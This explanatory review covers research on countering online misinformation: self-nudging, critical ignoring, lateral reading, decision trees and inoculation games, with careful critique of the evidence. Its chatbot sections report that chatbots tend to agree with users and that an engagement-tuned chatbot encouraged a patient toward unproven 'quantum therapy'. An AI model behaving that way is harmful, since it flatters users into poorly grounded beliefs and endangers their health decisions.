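People can self-nudge against misinformation as well. Stock's *Self-Nudging for Accuracy to Reduce Misinformation Sharing Online* describes an experiment in which 965 participants learnt about a prompt to consider accuracy and then chose whether to see it. A 2023 poster by Stock, Hertwig and Lorenz-Spreen, *An accuracy self-nudge to reduce misinformation sharing online*, reports that people using such a prompt were more discerning about what they shared than a control group was. Part of that difference may be due to the kind of person who accepts the prompt.

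### What self-nudging cannot do

Self-nudgers can change only the settings that a platform gives them. They can move the Facebook icon but cannot change how Facebook ranks its feed. Kozyreva and colleagues therefore want regulators to secure more control for users, and to protect personal data regardless of what users do.

People who feel in control of their private information may become more willing to disclose sensitive details, a drawback that researchers call the control paradox. Facebook users, for instance, can choose who sees each item on their profile, but they have very little say over what the company, outside apps or even their friends do with it. Privacy settings can therefore make people feel safer than they are. This is a particular problem for self-nudging, which relies on people feeling that they can shape their surroundings.

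Reijula and Hertwig accept that people with little motivation or mental energy are unlikely to set up a self-nudge. Once set up, however, it can work when motivation is low, because a changed default needs no further effort. That advantage lasts only as long as people leave the nudge in place. In *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts*, 252 of the 472 people who checked in daily with a self-control app were receiving no nudges from it, because they had switched them off or set the threshold too high. When the researchers prompted such users to adjust their settings, 46% accepted.

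Reijula and Hertwig also worry about side effects. Someone who has resisted the peanuts may feel entitled to another glass of wine, and a life full of targets and reminders may become less spontaneous. They reasonably judge that too little self-control causes more suffering than too much.

### Choosing not to know

A self-nudger who hides a news app still has to decide what to do with the news that gets through. In *Homo Ignorans* (2016), Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel used the term deliberate ignorance for a person's or group's conscious choice not to seek or use information. They were especially interested in information that is very easy to get and might be very useful. Turning down such information is odd if knowing more always helps people make better decisions.

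Knowing more can make things worse online, because attention is limited and some people try to waste it. Kozyreva and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese government creates about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly to distract from its failings rather than to argue with its critics. Reading these comments carefully to rebut them would serve that purpose.

Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig illustrate the benefits of ignorance with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. The jury gives up information about who is playing because it might bias their judgment of how well they play. The monograph credits these auditions with a substantial part of the rise in the number of women in orchestras, citing an analysis by the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Goldin and Rouse warned that some of their estimates were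 imprecise and that they found a persistent opposite effect in semi-final rounds, where women did worse behind a screen. Critics such as the statistician Andrew Gelman have argued that the data are too noisy to support the strong claims people base on them. The reasoning for using a screen still holds, but it depends on knowing in advance which information to hide, and people scrolling through a feed seldom know that.

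A patient with a serious illness may decide not to ask how long they have left. Kozyreva and colleagues argue that this need not be irrational, since the patient may want to live without the burden of a forecast that could be wrong. The example fits Hertwig and Engel's definition well, because a prognosis can be valuable in choosing between treatments or putting one's affairs in order. But the patient gives up that information for peace of mind, so the example supports a right not to know more than it supports ignorance as a way to better judgment. It also differs from skipping clickbait, which involves giving up almost no useful information.

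As examples of deliberate ignorance, Kozyreva and colleagues suggest not typing symptoms into a search engine and ignoring medical advice from influencers, celebrities and forum commenters. They mention a review that found only three websites meeting its standard for evidence-based health information: Cochrane Evidence, Informed Health and PubMed Health. PubMed Health had closed in 2018, two years before the monograph appeared. Ignoring miracle cures is sensible, but never looking up symptoms is riskier, because a person with warning signs of a stroke needs to recognise them quickly. It would be safer to go straight to a site one already trusts, such as that of Britain's National Health Service, and ignore the rest.

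### From deliberate to critical ignoring

Deliberate ignorance differs from apathy because it takes effort. An apathetic person doesn't care about the news, while someone practising deliberate ignorance may care a great deal and has to resist a tempting headline. It is harder to distinguish deliberate ignorance from an echo chamber. Kozyreva and colleagues say they are not recommending echo chambers, but a partisan who consciously refuses to read the other side's newspapers also meets Hertwig and Engel's definition. A source's unreliability is a good reason to ignore it, but disagreeing with it is not, and people easily confuse the two.

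People must know something about a source before they can wisely ignore it as unreliable. Kozyreva and colleagues acknowledge this irony but take comfort from a study in which laypeople across the political spectrum, taken together, were quite good at telling better news outlets from worse ones. This is less reassuring than it seems, because a crowd's average rating can be accurate even when many of its members are wrong. A better answer is that judging a source takes much less knowledge than judging everything it publishes. A reader who learns that a lobby group runs a website can skip its articles without refuting each one.

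In 2023 Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig developed this answer with Sam Wineburg, a Stanford psychologist who had studied how fact-checkers work. In *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens*, they defined critical ignoring as choosing what to ignore and where to direct one's limited attention. It has three parts. Self-nudging means removing temptations from view. Lateral reading means checking what others say about a source, which gives people the knowledge they need to ignore wisely. The third part, not feeding the trolls, means blocking and reporting people who post to provoke or harass instead of replying to them.

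Critical ignoring is better advice than deliberate ignorance because it includes a way to decide what to ignore. But evidence that its component strategies work does not by itself show that the whole approach works. For example, a delay screen can keep people off Instagram without making them better at choosing which posts to skip when they do use it.

### Self-nudging with chatbots

*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, including Lewandowsky, 2026) applies boosts and self-nudges to chatbots. A search engine ranks existing pages, but a chatbot writes an answer for one user, can draw on earlier conversations, and tends to agree with that user. Users' beliefs shape their questions, the chatbot fits its answers to the users, and the users trust the answers and ask narrower questions next time. The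 paper calls this mutual adjustment "entanglement".

They expect it to produce "drift", a gradual and often unnoticed change in what people believe and do. Someone might start by exploring political arguments with a chatbot and end up posting its claims without checking them. Relatives who never use the chatbot may then pick up the same lax standards. Even accurate answers can cause drift, because a fluent one can make people more confident than the evidence warrants. Drift isn't always bad, since learning also changes people gradually.

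The remedy is better metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues propose simple routines for four moments:

| Moment | What to notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Whether a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse | Decide whether the chatbot is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner; plan to consult an independent source if the decision matters |
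| During the conversation | Confidence that comes quickly or without effort | Ask for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in another style |
| Over days or weeks | Asking the same question again in new words | Pause, or ask for alternatives |
| Before acting | A feeling that there is no need to check | Make an independent check that suits the stakes; delay important decisions |

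Users can also give the chatbot a standing instruction to play devil's advocate. This is a self-nudge in the strict sense, because users change the setting once and it then applies to every conversation by default.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues report no tests of these routines. They call for experiments that follow people over repeated conversations and measure whether they check more and whether the benefit wears off. Several of the routines begin when users notice that they have become too confident or that their questions have narrowed, yet the paper's main worry is that people do not notice such things. The standing instruction works without users noticing, but its counterarguments come from the same chatbot, so it cannot replace an independent check. People may also learn to skip a counterargument that appears under every answer, just as some users of the app one sec stopped minding the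 delay.

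## Lateral reading, decision trees and inoculation

Researchers usually test tools for judging online information, including decision aids and inoculation, by asking people to rate headlines. If people rate false headlines lower after the training, it may have worked, or they may just have become more suspicious of everything.

### Discernment and scepticism

Suppose a reader rates the reliability of four headlines from 1 to 7, takes a short course on fake news, and rates them again:

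| Headline | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 6 | 5 |
| B (true) | 4 | 3 |
| C (false) | 5 | 4 |
| D (false) | 2 | 1 |

The average rating of the false headlines has fallen from 3.5 to 2.5, but the average for the true ones has also fallen by a point. The reader's discernment, the ability to tell true from false content, hasn't changed. One way to measure discernment is to pair each true headline with each false one and count how often the true one has the higher rating. The reader gets three of the four pairs right both times, a score of 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. Signal detection theory uses this measure to separate discernment from response bias, a general tendency to call things true or false.

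Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, point out that the gap between the average ratings is not a reliable measure of discernment either. If the reader had rated every headline two points lower, headline D's rating could have fallen only to 1, the bottom of the scale. The gap would have shrunk from 1.5 points to 1, even though the reader would still rank the headlines in the same order.

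General suspicion does harm because most of the news people see is true. People also tend to be too suspicious already. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 194,438 participants in 40 countries, reports that people were slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. They still rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations.

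Facebook's "Tips to spot false news" tell readers to distrust catchy headlines, inspect the web address and the site's "about" page, and look for other reports of the story. In a randomised trial that Kozyreva and colleagues cite, people who read the tips rated both mainstream and false headlines as less accurate, but the drop was larger for false ones, at nearly 0.3 points on a four-point scale in the United States. The tips also worked in India, except among rural participants. These results suggest that the tips modestly improve discernment but also somewhat reduce trust in accurate news. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News Among U.S. Adults* notes that earlier gains from such tips lasted several weeks, but the intervention it tested also made people doubt accurate cancer news.

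### Lateral reading

People read laterally when they leave an unfamiliar page to look up its source elsewhere, rather than reading vertically, which means staying on the page and judging it by its design, web address and description of itself.

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. One task was to compare articles about bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members, and broke away from the Academy in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. Its site has an official-looking logo and the motto "Best for Children".

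Wineburg and McGrew gave each participant 0 to 2 points for their conclusions about the College's site. The fact-checkers all scored 2, while the historians averaged 0.7 and the students 0.16. Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable, but most of the students chose the College. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, then searched for its name, read its Wikipedia entry and found links there to newspaper reports. He returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds, knowing who had published it.

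Leaving the page was not enough. According to Stanford News (2017), some historians and students also read laterally but searched poorly, for example by clicking on the top result. Fact-checkers practised "click restraint", looking over the search results before opening any.

Researchers turned these habits into three questions that anyone can ask:

- Who is behind this information?
- What is the evidence?
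- What do other sources say?

Fact-checkers check information for a living, so comparing them with other people does not show that others can learn their habits. McGrew tested whether they can by giving 29 university students two 75-minute lessons built around an extended version of the three questions. These students were more than twice as likely to improve on a test of online reasoning as to do worse, while the 38 students in the control group were equally likely to do either. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small.

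In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test across an urban school district. Teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a required government course. The 271 students in these classes improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. Because of an earlier pilot with 441 students, the researchers taught fewer strategies and spent more time on lateral reading.

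In one lesson, the teacher first shows students how vertical reading fails. The Against Malaria Foundation's website might put them off with its plain design, ".com" address and request for money. When they search for the foundation, they learn that the charity evaluator GiveWell rates it highly. The teacher then shows a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a doctor with more than 280,000 followers. A search finds repeated warnings from the US Food and Drug Administration about illegal claims for his products. A tool for discernment should raise trust in reliable sources as well as lower it in unreliable ones, and lateral reading does both here.

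The test that Wineburg and colleagues used does less to separate discernment from general suspicion. Several tasks featured only a doubtful source, such as a climate website funded by fossil fuel companies, so students who had merely become more suspicious might have gained marks. Suspicion alone was less useful in other tasks, such as one where students had to choose between a well-sourced Wikipedia entry and a less reliable page on a university's website.

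### When searching makes things worse

Advice to "look it up" can make people more likely to believe false news. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which Americans judged recent news articles, with or without encouragement to search online. Professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same articles served as the correct answers. In the first experiment, the encouragement made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%. The effect was similar months after publication, when there had been time for fact-checks to appear. In another experiment, participants rated an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true.

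The last experiment used a browser extension to record what people searched for and what Google showed them. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a fair share of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues explain this with "data voids", topics on which a search engine finds little credible material. People can reach one by using a story's own words as search terms. Of the searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For an article that warned of an "engineered famine" in America, 63% of searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, compared with none of the searches for "famine" without that word.

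Searching also increased belief in true stories. In the two experiments that compared searchers with non-searchers, searchers' belief was higher by about 7 and 15 points for true stories and 6 and 11 points for false ones. Searchers in these experiments seem to have become more trusting in general, whereas fake-news training can make people more suspicious. But in the three experiments where people rated the same story twice, belief rose by about 7 points for false stories and only 2 to 5 for true ones, so people probably became worse at telling them apart.

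Searching does not always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching online. The study compared their ratings before and after the search, so they may have changed their ratings partly because they had more time to think.

Aslett and colleagues encouraged people to search but did not train them to investigate sources, so these findings do not refute lateral reading. Someone who searches for "engineered famine" finds other sites that tell the same story, which looks like confirmation. A search for the publisher's name is more likely to show who owns it and whether it has a record of making things up. This should help most when the publisher is well known. A new site may have no reputation to look up, in which case the lack of information is a reason for caution.

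### Checking sources with AI answers

Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the summary is wrong. They asked each of 261 people one of three medical questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and let them search for the answer. With ordinary results, 65.9% answered correctly. When a deliberately false AI summary appeared above the results, 43.2% did.

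Another group saw the same false summary next to a chatbot that coached them in lateral reading and click restraint but would not answer the question. In this group, 52.2% answered correctly, which was not a statistically significant improvement. People spent about three minutes with the coach, usually before searching. Only 42.4% opened any search result, compared with 85.2% of those who saw ordinary results and 64.2% of those who saw the summary alone. One participant complained to the coach that "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Teaching these skills in class may work better than coaching someone who wants a quick answer.

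The ordinary results were also skewed, with about twice as many short previews giving a plain yes as a plain no, and people preferred to click on those with a yes. Across all groups, 89.4% gave the right answer about melatonin, which does help with jet lag, but only 32.6% did so about traction, which does not help back pain. Reading several results offers little protection if most of them contain the same mistake.

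Because Bink and colleagues planted the errors, their experiment does not show how often real AI answers are wrong. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist and newsletter writer Tom Stafford quotes an estimate from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. They found that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem, and that 31% had serious problems with sourcing, such as missing or incorrect attributions. They tested the assistants available in 2025, and newer ones may do better. Sourcing errors matter especially for lateral reading, because readers can't investigate a source that an answer leaves out or misnames.

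The wording of a question matters with chatbots as well. In *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, Lopez‐Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2025) wrote lines for an imaginary patient who feared conventional medicine and was drawn to "quantum therapy". The standard version of ChatGPT replied that the therapy lacked scientific support and suggested ways to check it. The researchers also customised a version to keep users engaged, and it encouraged the patient instead. These examples come from single conversations, so they don't show how common such replies are. Lopez‐Lopez and colleagues recommend asking the same question in contrasting ways to see whether the answer changes, for example by asking why a treatment works and then why doctors reject it.

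The three questions still apply to AI answers, but to answer them, readers need to find out which sources the AI answer draws on, open them, and look up any they do not know. Asking a chatbot who funds a website is a reasonable start, as long as the chatbot links to evidence the reader can check.

### A three-question tree

A fast-and-frugal tree is a short sequence of yes-or-no questions, each of which can settle the decision. Medical teams in New York used one to sort the injured after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a patient could walk, treatment could wait. Otherwise, the team went on to the next question.

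Kozyreva and colleagues propose a decision tree for judging whether to trust something online, using the three questions drawn from fact-checkers. A "no" at any step means the reader should neither trust nor share the information.

A reader might see a post from the "Coastal Heart Institute" saying that a common painkiller doubles the risk of a heart attack. The reader first checks whether a trustworthy source is behind it. If a search shows that the institute belongs to a company selling herbal painkillers, the reader stops there. If the institute is part of a university hospital, the reader looks at the evidence. If the linked study involved only twelve rats, the reader stops. If it followed 50,000 patients, the reader checks what other sources say. The post passes if a drug regulator and other heart specialists report the same risk.

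The tree is quick because the first question is often enough to reach a decision. It is also strict because a post must pass every test. Suppose 90% of true posts and 30% of false ones pass each question, and errors on one question are independent of errors on the others. Only about 3% of false posts would pass all three, but 27% of true posts would fail at least one. Those error rates may be acceptable for deciding whether to share a post, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether to heed a flood warning.

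Such trees mislead when their questions rest on cues that are easy to fake. A respectable web address proves little, for example, although an odd one such as ".com.co" is a good reason for suspicion. Kozyreva and colleagues advise starting with the cues that are hardest to fake. Breaking news can fail the last question because nobody else has reported it yet, while a false story can pass if partisan sites have copied it from one another. The tree also forces a choice between trust and distrust, even though a claim is sometimes partly right or too new to judge. Kozyreva and colleagues present the tree as a design that researchers could test, and they report no trial of it.

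### Inoculation

Inoculation, or prebunking, prepares people for a manipulative technique before they encounter it. A warning tells them that someone may try to mislead them, and a refutation uses a weakened example to show them how the technique works.

In one experiment, researchers warned participants that some people try to cast doubt on the scientific consensus about climate change, then showed them an old tobacco advertisement with the claim "20,679 Physicians say 'Luckies are less irritating'". The advertisement used "fake experts", people with impressive-sounding titles but no relevant expertise. Participants could then recognise the same technique in the Oregon Petition, which denied that humans are changing the climate. It had 31,000 signatories, 99% of whom had no expertise in climate science.

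Debunking refutes a particular claim after people have seen it. It often leaves some of the false belief in place, and each new claim needs its own refutation. Inoculation against a technique can in principle protect people from many claims that use it, including ones nobody has made yet.

The best-known example is Bad News, a free online game in which players try to win followers by spreading disinformation. They learn six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. In a study of about 14,000 players, ratings of false news fell by an average of 0.52 standard deviations after the game. The drop was larger (0.89) among players who had been most easily fooled beforehand, though people with extreme scores tend to move closer to the average on a second test anyway. The study had no control group, but the follow-up, *Good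 News about Bad News* by Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), included one and found a similar effect of 0.60.

### Does the game teach discernment?

In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed the data on Bad News, using signal detection theory to account for true headlines as well. In all but two cases, players had become more inclined to call any headline false but no better at telling true from false. In the controlled trial, for example, discernment rose by a statistically insignificant 0.09 standard deviations, while scepticism rose by 0.47.

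Both exceptions have possible explanations. The original study used true headlines so famous that players rated them near the top of the scale from the start. Those ratings had little room to rise, so the study could not accurately measure the game's effect on discernment. In the other study, 1,002 Indian participants improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but they all saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues therefore gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversed the order for about half of them. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, discernment was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Their test had weaknesses too, with only two true headlines in each set and no control group.

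In reply, supporters of inoculation reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall. The team included Lewandowsky, who co-wrote the monograph, and Sander van der Linden, who helped to develop Bad News.

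This reply moved Stafford back towards thinking that inoculation works. He still has doubts because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments does not remove it. He also points to an independent 2024 study that found more scepticism but no gain in discernment.

Another meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pooled 42 studies of many kinds of inoculation. Inoculated people believed misinformation less (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information more (by 0.20), but were not significantly less willing to share misinformation. Seabrooke and colleagues note that in the studies included in both this analysis and the 2023 one, belief in real news mostly fell. The effects of inoculation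 can also be narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people became slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action, but no better at judging the other statements.

Much of the dispute is about what people learn to distinguish. Someone who has learnt to spot emotional or polarising language will do well if false headlines use it and true ones don't. But reputable newspapers also publish polarising stories, and a dull falsehood may use none of the six techniques. The large effects first reported for Bad News overstate how much it improves discernment. A small improvement remains plausible, and the evidence for it would be stronger if independent laboratories found it with a wide range of realistic headlines.

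Practice with feedback might help, because players would learn when their suspicion was mistaken. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added such exercises to the game and found that discernment improved. But the gain in their controlled experiment was only 0.06 standard deviations, which Seabrooke and colleagues consider negligible.

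People soon begin to forget what inoculation teaches them. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises experiments by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues, who found that the effects of texts and videos could last a month, while those of games faded sooner. Reminders prolonged the protection, and short videos worked as well as long ones.
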